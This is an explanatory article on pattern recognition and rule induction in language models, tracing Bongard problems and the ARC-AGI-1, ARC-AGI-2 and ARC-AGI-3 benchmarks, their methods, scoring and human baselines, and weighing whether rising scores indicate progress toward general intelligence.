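# Pattern recognition in frontier language models and whether its gains are steps toward general intelligence

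## What pattern recognition means, and the argument from it to general intelligence

Pattern recognition is the detection of a regularity in data and the use of that regularity to classify, continue or transform new data. Since late 2024, one demanding form of it, working out an unknown rule from a few examples, has become central to an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an artificial system with the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to fail tests of this skill, but the newest models come close to full marks on some of them. Some researchers and executives read this as progress toward AGI. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, Scientific American, September 2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has gone further and suggested that AGI may have arrived, or be about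 to, with the release of its model Astra that month. Others think the scores measure something much narrower.

Both sides talk about pattern recognition, and they often mean different things by it. It helps to begin with what the machines do.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given any run of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The probability of a whole text x, made up of tokens s₁ to sₙ, is then a product:

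p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance of one token given everything before it. To produce text, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a mathematical function that in current models has billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network learns grammar and Abraham Lincoln's birthplace without anyone programming them in, because both help with the prediction. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes the result as a model of the token sequences that an enormous population of humans collectively produces, which is different from a model of any one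 speaker.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still take on a new task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The prompt shows "5 3 0" followed by "3 5", "7 6 1" followed by "6 7", and "9 2 3" followed by "2 9", then ends with "4 8 5". The correct continuation is "8 4", because each answer swaps the first two digits and drops the last. Completing "Abraham Lincoln was born in" instead requires information stored in the weights during training. Most of what models do mixes the two, and a correct answer alone does not show which of them produced it.

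A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. On a puzzle, it can propose a rule, try it on the examples, find that it fails on the second one, and propose another. This extra writing uses more computation, which takes time and money. Computation used to answer a question, rather than to train the model, is called test-time compute. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, once advised users to choose OpenAI's reasoning model o3 if they wanted the highest accuracy and would accept a higher cost and a longer wait.

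Longer written reasoning is only one way to use test-time compute. In *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) take the worked examples that come with a grid puzzle and make many variants by shuffling the colours and rotating or flipping the grids. They then briefly retrain the network on these variants before it answers. This changes the weights during the test, so the method goes beyond in-context learning.

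### Three senses of the phrase

A spam filter is trained on thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. It learns which words and senders go with each label, then uses those regularities to sort new messages. This is *classification*. The filter assigns each message to an existing category and doesn't have to create a new one.

*Continuation* means extending a sequence by finding the regularity in the sequence itself. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, nearly everyone writes 8, but 10 also fits if each number from the third onward is the sum of the two before it.

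The most demanding sense is *rule induction*, which means inferring from a few examples a rule not given in advance, and applying it to a new case. Suppose the letter string abc changes to abd. What should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, on the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor in the alphabet". *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, which describes a program called Copycat that solved such puzzles, lists some rivals:

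| Answer | Rule |
|---|---|
| ijl | Replace the rightmost letter by its successor |
| ijd | Replace the rightmost letter by d |
| ijk | Replace every c by d (ijk has no c) |
| abd | Replace any string by abd |

All of these rules fit the example perfectly, and so do infinitely many others. Cole and Osman formally define the task in grid puzzles as finding a function f such that f(xⱼ) = yⱼ for every example pair (xⱼ, yⱼ), then applying f to the test input. Many functions satisfy this condition, and the formula leaves out the hard part, which is choosing the one that people find natural.

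That can take some flexibility. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) gives harder versions of the same puzzle. If the target is ppqqrrss, the solver has to treat each pair of letters as a single letter. If it is xyz, the last letter has no successor, so the obvious rule can't be applied.

The recent claims about AGI concern rule induction. Critics who say a model does "mere pattern recognition" usually mean classification. They think the model matches a puzzle to something in its training data, much as a spam filter matches an email. So the two sides can agree that a model recognises patterns and still disagree about whether it infers rules or only matches puzzles to earlier examples.

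A complication is that a language model does all its work by continuing text. *Talking About Large Language Models* describes what a model does with examples in a prompt as pattern completion. People often write series of items that follow one pattern, so the most likely continuation is another item of the same kind. That seems right as a description of how the model produces its answer, but it doesn't tell us how hard the answer was to find. To continue "4 8 5," correctly, something in the network has to pick up the swap and the deletion. The same paper allows that a large enough model could plausibly acquire a completion mechanism with some degree of generality. Every language model only predicts the next token, including any that can induce rules, so this fact cannot settle whether a given model does induce them.

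### From Bongard's puzzles to language models

The demanding sense of the phrase goes back at least to 1967, when the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published *Pattern Recognition*, a book containing 100 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what distinguishes the two groups. Some answers are easy, such as triangles versus quadrilaterals. In another puzzle, the shapes on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other have a vertical one, a concept few people will have had in mind beforehand. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt et al., 2024) distinguishes solving these puzzles, which means looking for a concept that describes a whole set of diagrams, from classification, which means looking for a known concept in a single diagram.

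Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who devised the letter-string puzzles, made Bongard's problems famous in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) quotes his view that skill at them lies "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence", if such a thing exists. Programs did badly at them for decades. *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018) mentions one that solved 41 of the 100, but only because researchers had translated the drawings into logical formulas by hand. Another reliably solved about 10.

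Models that take both images and text have done better. Wüst and colleagues found that o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, solved 43 of the 100 puzzles, although every model they tested failed one whose answer was "right" versus "left". When they gave o1 ten candidate answers for each puzzle, it solved 91. Much of the difficulty may lie in thinking of the rule, or, as the researchers point out, ten options may be few enough to solve by elimination.

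The 20 people in the same study averaged about 47 correct answers on 99 of the puzzles, and the best five averaged about 63. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 44 right, and 51 when it also wrote small programs to check its candidate rules against the drawings. The two studies graded answers differently, so a gap of three or four puzzles from the human average is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

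Bongard's puzzles and their solutions have been in print for decades, so a model may simply have memorized them. Langenfeld and colleagues tested this by swapping the positive and negative examples, and accuracy barely changed (83.5% before, 83.8% after). They conclude, cautiously, that memorization does not fully explain the performance. But the test was limited, because the model already had the rule and only needed to sort drawings by it. This leaves open whether the model recalled some of the rules when it had to find them itself.

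Mirchandani and colleagues studied the question in text-only models. Their main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a transformation from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They wrote each grid as rows of digits and had the model continue the text. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, solved 85 of 800 puzzles, or about 11%. A version of GPT-4 solved 77. A brute-force search through combinations of hand-designed grid operations had solved 130.

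Earlier attempts had scored near zero, and the researchers traced this to formatting. Written without spaces, "8686" could reach the model as two tokens, "86" and "86", which hides a pattern in the single digits. The researchers also worried that the test puzzles might have been in the training data, since ARC's puzzles were public. So they replaced the ten digits with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, in one case using "offence" for 0 and "Subject" for 1. Across five such random alphabets, text-davinci-003 still solved about 44 puzzles on average.

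This result supports both sides a little. The model had almost certainly never seen those puzzles in those symbols, so recall of the grids cannot fully explain its successes. But a solver that had grasped the rule should do equally well with any symbols, and this model's score fell by about half. The model failed nine puzzles in ten, so "General pattern machines" was a generous title, and the paper's text uses the more modest phrase "basic versions" of such machines.

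Large language models have since become the dominant approach to the original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, and to its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARCANA* (2026). The best scores on both are many times what they were in 2023.

### The argument in four premises

People who move from these scores to a conclusion about AGI seldom write out the steps between. Here is one way to do so:

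1. Scores on rule-induction tests have crossed a threshold.
2. The scores reflect the intended ability, which is to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.
3. The ability carries beyond the test, to tasks of other kinds.
4. General intelligence needs that ability, so having more of it brings AGI closer.

The four premises imply that the recent gains have brought AGI closer, but not that it has arrived. That conclusion would need a further premise, either that rule induction is enough for general intelligence or that models already have whatever else it requires. Refuting one of the four premises would show only that these scores are poor evidence that AGI is near, not that it is far away.

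Most of the well-known disputes challenge premise 1. People argue about which version of a test counts, how much test-time compute a model may use, or what software surrounds it. Both sides can cite the history of the tests. After ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, reasoning systems from every major laboratory did badly on it, and ARC Prize announced that AGI still needed new ideas. Scores then rose on that test as well. It is debatable whether this marked a meaningful threshold or was the usual pattern of scores improving after a benchmark is released.

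Premise 2 draws the most criticism, and an older case described by Mitchell shows why. RAVEN is a large set of puzzles modelled on an intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a grid of figures with one missing and offers eight candidates for the gap. RAVEN's designers had made the seven wrong candidates by changing one attribute of the right one, so anyone could find the right one by picking the most common shape, shading and size. Another group then trained a network on the candidates without the grid. It scored about 90%, while college students who saw the whole puzzle had scored about 84%. The network had learned a shortcut, a rule that fits the examples but relies on features the designers did not intend.

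The worry about shortcuts extends to language models. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Lewis and Mitchell, who gave people and models letter-string puzzles in shuffled alphabets. People did significantly better than every model. One typical wrong answer replaced the last letter with a fixed character, which is the "ijd" rule from the table above. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1 70B falls further the more the alphabet is shuffled. These models are older than the ones behind the current claims, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what we would find today.

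Another objection to premise 2 concerns how the model reached its answers, even if they are right. Langenfeld and colleagues distinguish induction, in which a solver first constructs an explicit rule, from transduction, in which it goes straight from the examples to an answer. The answer alone doesn't show which of these the model used. Even a model that states the correct rule may be relying on something else when it sorts the pictures, so some researchers study models' internal workings. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) traces how small models handle simple rules, including rules for letter strings, to particular internal components. It interprets these components as a symbolic circuit that examples in the prompt strengthen. How much this objection matters depends on whether "ability" means getting the right results reliably or getting them in a certain way.

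The dispute over premise 3 is about transfer, which means applying an ability to tasks unlike those on which a system acquired it. People do not train extensively for an intelligence test, and Mitchell points out that doing so would spoil the test as a measure of general ability. The networks that did well on such puzzles by 2021 had trained on at least thousands of them and could not transfer the skill to any other task. The same question applies to Cole and Osman's newer system. It reached 58% on ARC's private test puzzles, which its makers had never seen, but they had built and trained it for puzzles of that kind. General-purpose language models can do many other things, but it is unclear whether a higher puzzle score predicts that they will do those things better. More evidence is needed on this, as *ARCANA* notes that systematic testing of far analogies, which connect distant real-world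 concepts, remains limited.

People who agree about all the scores still disagree about premise 4. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because predicting words well requires knowledge of the world and makes an unlimited range of tasks possible. If he is right, recent gains can't be steps toward AGI, because it already exists. Joscha Bach, a researcher who has worked on AGI since before companies adopted the term, thinks a truly intelligent system should be far more compact than a person and learn better from much less reading. By that standard, a puzzle score means little unless we know how much training and test-time compute went into it.

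## Inferring a rule from a few examples: the grid puzzles ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The claim that scores on rule induction have crossed a threshold rests mostly on two collections of grid puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first, which now goes by the name ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He later co-founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and that tests AI systems on both. So the people who design the puzzles also check most of the scores, and they are often the first to explain what the scores mean. (A third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses games instead of puzzles.)

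### One puzzle from start to finish

A task shows the solver a few demonstrations, usually between two and five, and then a test input. Each demonstration pairs an input grid with the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule, then choose the size of the output grid for the test input and fill in its cells. It gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong.

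Here is a small invented example, with digits for colours and 0 for the background:

```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Demonstration 3

2 2 0 0     2 2       0 0 0 4     4         0 0 0 6     5 5
2 2 0 0  →  2 2       1 0 0 4  →  4         0 0 0 6  →  5 5
0 0 0 3               0 0 0 4     4         5 5 0 6
0 0 0 0               0 0 0 0               5 5 0 0

Test input

8 0 0 0 0
8 0 7 0 0
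8 0 7 7 0  →  ?
8 0 0 7 7
0 0 0 0 0
```

Every input contains two shapes, and the output is one of them, cut out of its grid. What decides which one? In the first two demonstrations the surviving shape touches the top edge, and it is also the taller of the two. Either of those could be the rule. The third demonstration eliminates both, because the column of 6s is taller and touches the top, yet the 5s survive. "Keep the shape with the most cells" fits all three (4 cells against 1, 3 against 1, 4 against 3). In the test input the 7s have five cells and the 8s have four, so the answer is:

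```
7 0 0
7 7 0
0 7 7
```

A solver that had settled on "keep the taller shape" would have wrongly drawn a column of four 8s. A solver using "keep the shape that needs the biggest box around it" would have given the right answer and scored the same as one using the intended rule, because the two rules agree on all four grids.

The puzzle requires little knowledge beyond how to count and how to see touching cells of one colour as a single object. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) calls such assumptions Core Knowledge and notes that children typically acquire them before the age of four. Core Knowledge also includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things act toward a goal, as well as simple geometry such as symmetry and connectedness. No task needs language or facts about the world.

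This restriction is meant to ensure that differences in score come from reasoning rather than schooling. It works reasonably well for people, but less well for a language model that may have been trained on hundreds of ARC puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) believes that such exposure has helped recent models by an unknown amount.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks. Of these, 800 are public: 400 easy ones for training and 400 harder ones that researchers can use to evaluate their own systems. Another 100 are private. Competition entrants submit their programs, which run on those tasks without an internet connection, so the organisers never have to share the puzzles.

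That arrangement is impossible for a commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers, because ARC Prize has to send it the puzzles. ARC Prize tests these models on a separate semi-private set of 100 tasks, which are unpublished but have by now reached several companies' servers. ARC-AGI-2 follows the same scheme, with 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks.

A competition score and a commercial model's score therefore usually come from different puzzles. Two systems have results on both the private and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1. The 2024 competition winner scored 53.5% on the private set and 56.0% on the semi-private set, and the 2020 winner scored about 20% and 17%. These gaps of two or three points are small compared with the score changes that people argue about. Public scores are less comparable because the public evaluation tasks have generally been easier than the private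 ones.

The original human baseline for the private tasks came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. In a later New York University study, ten online workers attempted each public evaluation task, and for 99% of the tasks at least one of the ten succeeded. This shows that the puzzles are solvable but gives little evidence of how many a typical person would solve alone. ARC Prize set a target of 85% for machines and offered $600,000 for reaching it.

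### Searching for a program that fits

GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model in 2020, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks. In that year's competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. The winner, who competed as icecuber, reached about 20% by brute-force search.

Brute-force search starts from a list of grid operations that a programmer has written, such as "rotate", "keep the largest object" and "crop to the object". The software tries every operation on the demonstrations, then every sequence of two, then every sequence of three. When a sequence turns every demonstration input into the correct output, the software applies it to the test input. It would solve the invented puzzle quickly, because "keep the largest object" followed by "crop" is only two steps long. Longer rules take far more searching, because 100 operations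 make 10,000 sequences of two and 100 million sequences of four.

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, and nearly all the successful entries used some form of brute force. Chollet and his colleagues concede that about half the test may therefore have provided little information about general intelligence.

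Progress was slow for the next few years. The best private score was still about 34% at the start of 2024, although developers had scaled their language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, solved 5% of the semi-private set when ARC Prize simply showed it the puzzles.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, then got 43% out of the same model. His method combined the older search with a language model's ability to write code:

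1. Show GPT-4o the demonstrations and ask for a Python program that performs the transformation.
2. Repeat this until there are thousands of different programs.
3. Run every program on the demonstration inputs and compare the results with the demonstration outputs.
4. Send the most promising failures back to GPT-4o to debug.
5. Apply the programs that fit best to the test input.

GPT-4o's weights were the same at 5% and at 43%. This kind of sampling can only succeed if at least one of the guesses is a correct program, so the model must have been able to write one for many of these tasks, at least occasionally. It lacked a way to tell its good guesses from its bad ones. Greenblatt supplied this with an interpreter to run the code and a script to compare grids. Software of this kind around a model is called a harness.

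The score of a method like this also depends on how much compute it uses. In their report on the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues estimate that it could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. They conclude that a score now reflects both the method and its compute budget.

### Retraining the model for each puzzle

The best entries in the 2024 competition used a different method, test-time training, which retrains a network on each puzzle. Cole and Osman pioneered it and, competing as MindsAI, scored 55.5% on the private tasks. They did not release their code, so the prize went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5%.

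The method has a long preparation stage. A team first trains a language model on a large number of ARC-like puzzles, many of them generated by computer. One such collection contains 400,000. Then, for each new task in the test:

1. Generate variants of the demonstrations by recolouring, rotating or flipping the grids.
2. Train the model briefly on these variants, which adjusts its weights to this one task.
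3. Have the adjusted model write the output grid directly, without first stating a rule.
4. Pick an answer, discard the adjusted model and start again from the original for the next task.

In the invented puzzle, turning or recolouring the grid does not change which shape is largest, so the variants push the model to rely on size rather than incidental features such as position. The ARChitects used the same idea to select answers, favouring those that stayed the same when the puzzle was transformed.

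Retraining made a large difference. At the end of 2024, no system that wrote the output grid directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%. The method was also cheap, since Kaggle entries had 12 hours on one graphics processor for all 100 tasks, worth about $10, or ten cents a task. But it relies on outside help even more than Greenblatt's method does. Someone with access to the weights has to generate the variants and run the training, which an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot cannot do.

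Writing programs and predicting grids directly also turned out to solve noticeably different puzzles, and some of the strongest systems combined them.

### o3-preview

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, now usually called o3-preview. It solved 75.7% of the semi-private tasks with 6 samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" but said he did not think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks.

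The change was in the chain of reasoning, the written steps in which a reasoning model tries out rules before it answers. o3-preview's chains were very long, at about 335,000 tokens per task in the cheaper setting and 57 million in the expensive one, calculated from ARC Prize's token counts.

Chollet's explanation, which he described as speculation, was that the model searches through possible chains of thought, with some kind of evaluator steering it toward the promising ones. If he is right, this resembles Greenblatt's search, except that the rules are written in English instead of Python. That difference matters because running a Python program shows whether it reproduces the demonstration, while a rule in English has to be judged by a model, which can be wrong.

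Long reasoning is the first of these methods that a model can carry out by itself, because it needs no interpreter and no retraining. However, o3-preview did not work entirely by itself, since something still had to turn 1,024 samples into an answer. OpenAI did not disclose how that worked.

OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks, which exist for that purpose. But ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much the training had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, and it scored 53% on the semi-private set at its medium setting.

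The cost of this version of o3 is uncertain. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an early figure of $6,677 for the 400 public tasks in the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. For the semi-private tasks, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, estimate $200 per task in the cheaper setting and $20,000 in the expensive one. ARC Prize now puts these at $26 and $4,560. The estimates changed because OpenAI had set no price for this version, so ARC Prize borrowed the prices of other models and changed them twice.

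On any of these figures, raising the score from about 76 to 88 points took about 172 times as much computation as reaching 76. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. The cheaper run stayed within the ARC Prize leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit, but the expensive one exceeded it many times over.

### A harder test

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but uses longer rules. Many tasks combine several rules, or apply one rule repeatedly so that each step depends on the last. In others, the rule depends on context. In an ARC-AGI-2 version of the invented puzzle, the solver might have to cut out the largest shape and give it the colour of the smallest one, but only if the grid has a border. In one real task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects and fits them into holes of the same shape. The designers hoped that these changes to the rules would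 defeat brute-force search.

ARC Prize also measured human performance more rigorously for ARC-AGI-2 than for ARC-AGI-1. Between November 2024 and May 2025, it paid 407 members of the public $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved, to attend 90-minute sessions in a conference room. It kept a task in the test only if at least two people had solved it. On the tasks it kept, participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. Neither profession nor programming experience nor self-rated mathematical ability clearly predicted who did well.

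Chollet and colleagues report that people took an average of 2.7 minutes per ARC-AGI-2 task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an average of about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. By either figure, people took longer on the ARC-AGI-2 tasks but found them manageable.

Models of the time could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, even though some had looked close to human on ARC-AGI-1, which uses the same format. In May 2025 the released o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting, and the 2024 competition winner scored 2.5%. Chollet and his colleagues generally treat scores below 5% as noise.

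### Refinement loops

That lasted less than a year. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, attribute much of the progress to the refinement loop, a procedure that repeatedly uses feedback to make a candidate solution slightly better. Test-time training fits this definition because it improves the model's weights, but the loops that attracted attention in 2025 improved written solutions.

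Jeremy Berman's version has a model propose many sets of instructions in English, tests them on the demonstrations, and uses the results to write better ones. On the invented puzzle, the model might first propose "keep the taller shape". When this fails on the third demonstration, the loop would pass the failure back to the model, which might then propose "keep the shape with the most cells". *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Berman's results with xAI's model Grok-4 as 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

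Greenblatt's debugging step was already a small loop of this kind, and later systems relied on it far more. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that makes eight separate runs per task, each of which writes a program and then repairs it up to nine times. The system then selects two of the final programs by vote, one for each permitted attempt. It scored 56.25% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash but only about 4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A loop can improve a model's guesses, but evidently only if the initial guesses are good enough.

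The clearest measurement of what a harness adds comes from one that the developer Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize verified that it raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. By Poetiq's own figures, the harness did about as well with Claude Opus 4.5, at around $60 per task.

These harnesses rely on software outside the model to store candidates, run or test them, report errors and decide when to stop. A reasoning model can do some of this work in its chain of thought. In ARC Prize's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its current solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints, then looks again. Longer reasoning isn't always necessary, however. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 reasoning tokens, while its more deliberate version, Deep Think, used 138,000 to solve the same task.

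ARC Prize predicted in December 2025 that developers would build such loops into their own systems. Models soon reached much higher scores without a third party's harness, though built-in loops may not be the reason. The last two rows below come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*, its running table of scores.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Basis for the figure |
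|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | – | Tested by Chollet and colleagues |
| Nov 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 | Official competition score, private tasks |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Verified by ARC Prize |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | Verified by ARC Prize |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | Listed in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* |
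| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash with a debugging loop | 56.25% | – | Developers' own figure |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (max effort) | 90.4% | – | Verified by ARC Prize |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – | Listed by ARC Prize |

GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's result in the same month for about half the price. NVARC, the competition winner, cost far less than either. It used test-time training and a large supply of synthetic puzzles under tight hardware limits, so its 24% and the commercial models' scores measure rather different things.

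Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report that search without any neural network scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. This is their own figure, on public puzzles, but it suggests that program search can still solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though it works less well than on ARC-AGI-1.

GPT-6.2 and several of its competitors now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the two original human testers. On ARC-AGI-2, the comparison depends on whether the models are measured against a group of people or one person. ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the tasks, which is true because it removed any task that fewer than two people had solved. The 100% is therefore what a group of testers can solve between them. The 66% figure is closer to what one person did in one session, and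 it may understate what people can do, because ARC Prize counted any task that someone had looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt. Claude Opus 5 was well above 66% by July 2026, and GPT-6.2 is still about four points short of the group's 100%.

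## Learning an unfamiliar game without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, has the solver play a small video game without instructions. In a grid puzzle, the solver sees all the evidence at the start and knows it must produce an output grid. In these games, it has to act to get any evidence, and it has to work out what counts as winning. The best scores on this test rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, although the last part of that rise depends on how much the surrounding software lets the model remember.

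### How a game works

In cd82, one of the public games, the player controls a paint container. (ARC Prize identifies games only by codes so that the names give nothing away.) One key rotates the container, another dips it, and the player completes a level by recreating a target pattern in the top-left corner. Nobody tells the player any of this. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the prompt that models received at launch, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise explains only how to reply. People in ARC Prize's own tests got the same information.

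The designers divide what a player needs into four abilities. In cd82, *exploration* means pressing keys to see what they do. *Modelling* means turning those observations into a general rule, such as that the container's orientation determines which side gets the paint. *Goal-setting* means noticing that the pattern in the corner is something to copy. *Planning and execution* means choosing a sequence of turns and dips that copies it, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

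Modelling is rule induction in a new setting, but the other three abilities go beyond what the grid puzzles required. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study in which people think aloud while they play, draws a similar contrast, noting that players have to discover both the mechanisms and the goal by interacting with the game. These added demands make ARC-AGI-3 a broader test than its predecessors, but they also make a score harder to interpret. A model could do badly because it can't infer the rules, or because it infers them and then forgets them.

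The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The public games each have six to ten levels. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games rely only on Core Knowledge and avoid numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

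ARC Prize also tried to limit how much luck and practice could help. It accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries, with exceptions for some opening levels. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones, so training on the public games should help relatively little.

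### The people who set the baseline

ARC Prize tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Its paper reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Participants had one attempt at each game they saw, usually with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Participants received about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished.

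About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is about the testers as a group, as it was for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the others, add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

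For each level, ARC Prize sets the human baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. (With an even number of people, it uses the higher of the two middle counts.) The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, and it includes the actions that player took to find out how the level worked.

The baseline was originally the second-best player's performance. ARC Prize changed it in April 2026 because one lucky early choice could decide who came second. It reports that this change and a smaller one to the scoring formula together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

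### How the score works

The test measures *action efficiency*, which is how few moves a player needs compared with the human baseline. The scoring formula has three steps:

```
Level:      S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Game:       E = the smaller of
                (w₁ + … + wₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)
                (w₁S₁ + … + wₙSₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Benchmark:  T = the average of E over all games
```

Here h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the player took. The weight w of a level is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The game has n levels, the player completes the first k of them, and unfinished levels score zero.

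Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 20. Then h/a is 0.5, and the model scores 0.5², or 25%, for the level. If it takes twice the human baseline on all five levels of a game, its weighted average is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 1.00 + 1.25) / 15, also 25%. If it keeps that pace but completes only the first three levels, it scores (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 15, or 10%.

Without the square, the player who needed twice as many actions would get 50%. The designers thought that was too generous, since they wanted the score to separate nearly human play from play that wastes many moves. The first line of the game formula stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by completing others in very few actions. A model that completes four of five levels can get at most 10/15, or about 67%. As printed, the formula also squares the 1.15 limit, so a level can score up to 132%,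 although the paper's text says 115%. In either case, no game can score above 100%.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on scores, because a model that finished at that point would get only 4% for the level.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that these choices guarantee high scores for humans and punish anything slightly below them, so that the result is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches people. The first half of this is a fair criticism of the label "100% human-solvable", since the people who failed drop out of the comparison.

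 The second half goes too far. A model that needed 26% more actions than the baseline on every level would still score about 63%.

### From under 1% to 30%

Systems without a language model did better than language models at first. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the winning entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to learn which actions would change the screen, and tried as many promising actions as it could. When the full test came out in March 2026, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The games were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a low score could come from organised trial and error.

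The next two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the game's score, so a model could reach 0.43% by clearing the first level of about five of the 55 semi-private games at human speed and nothing else.

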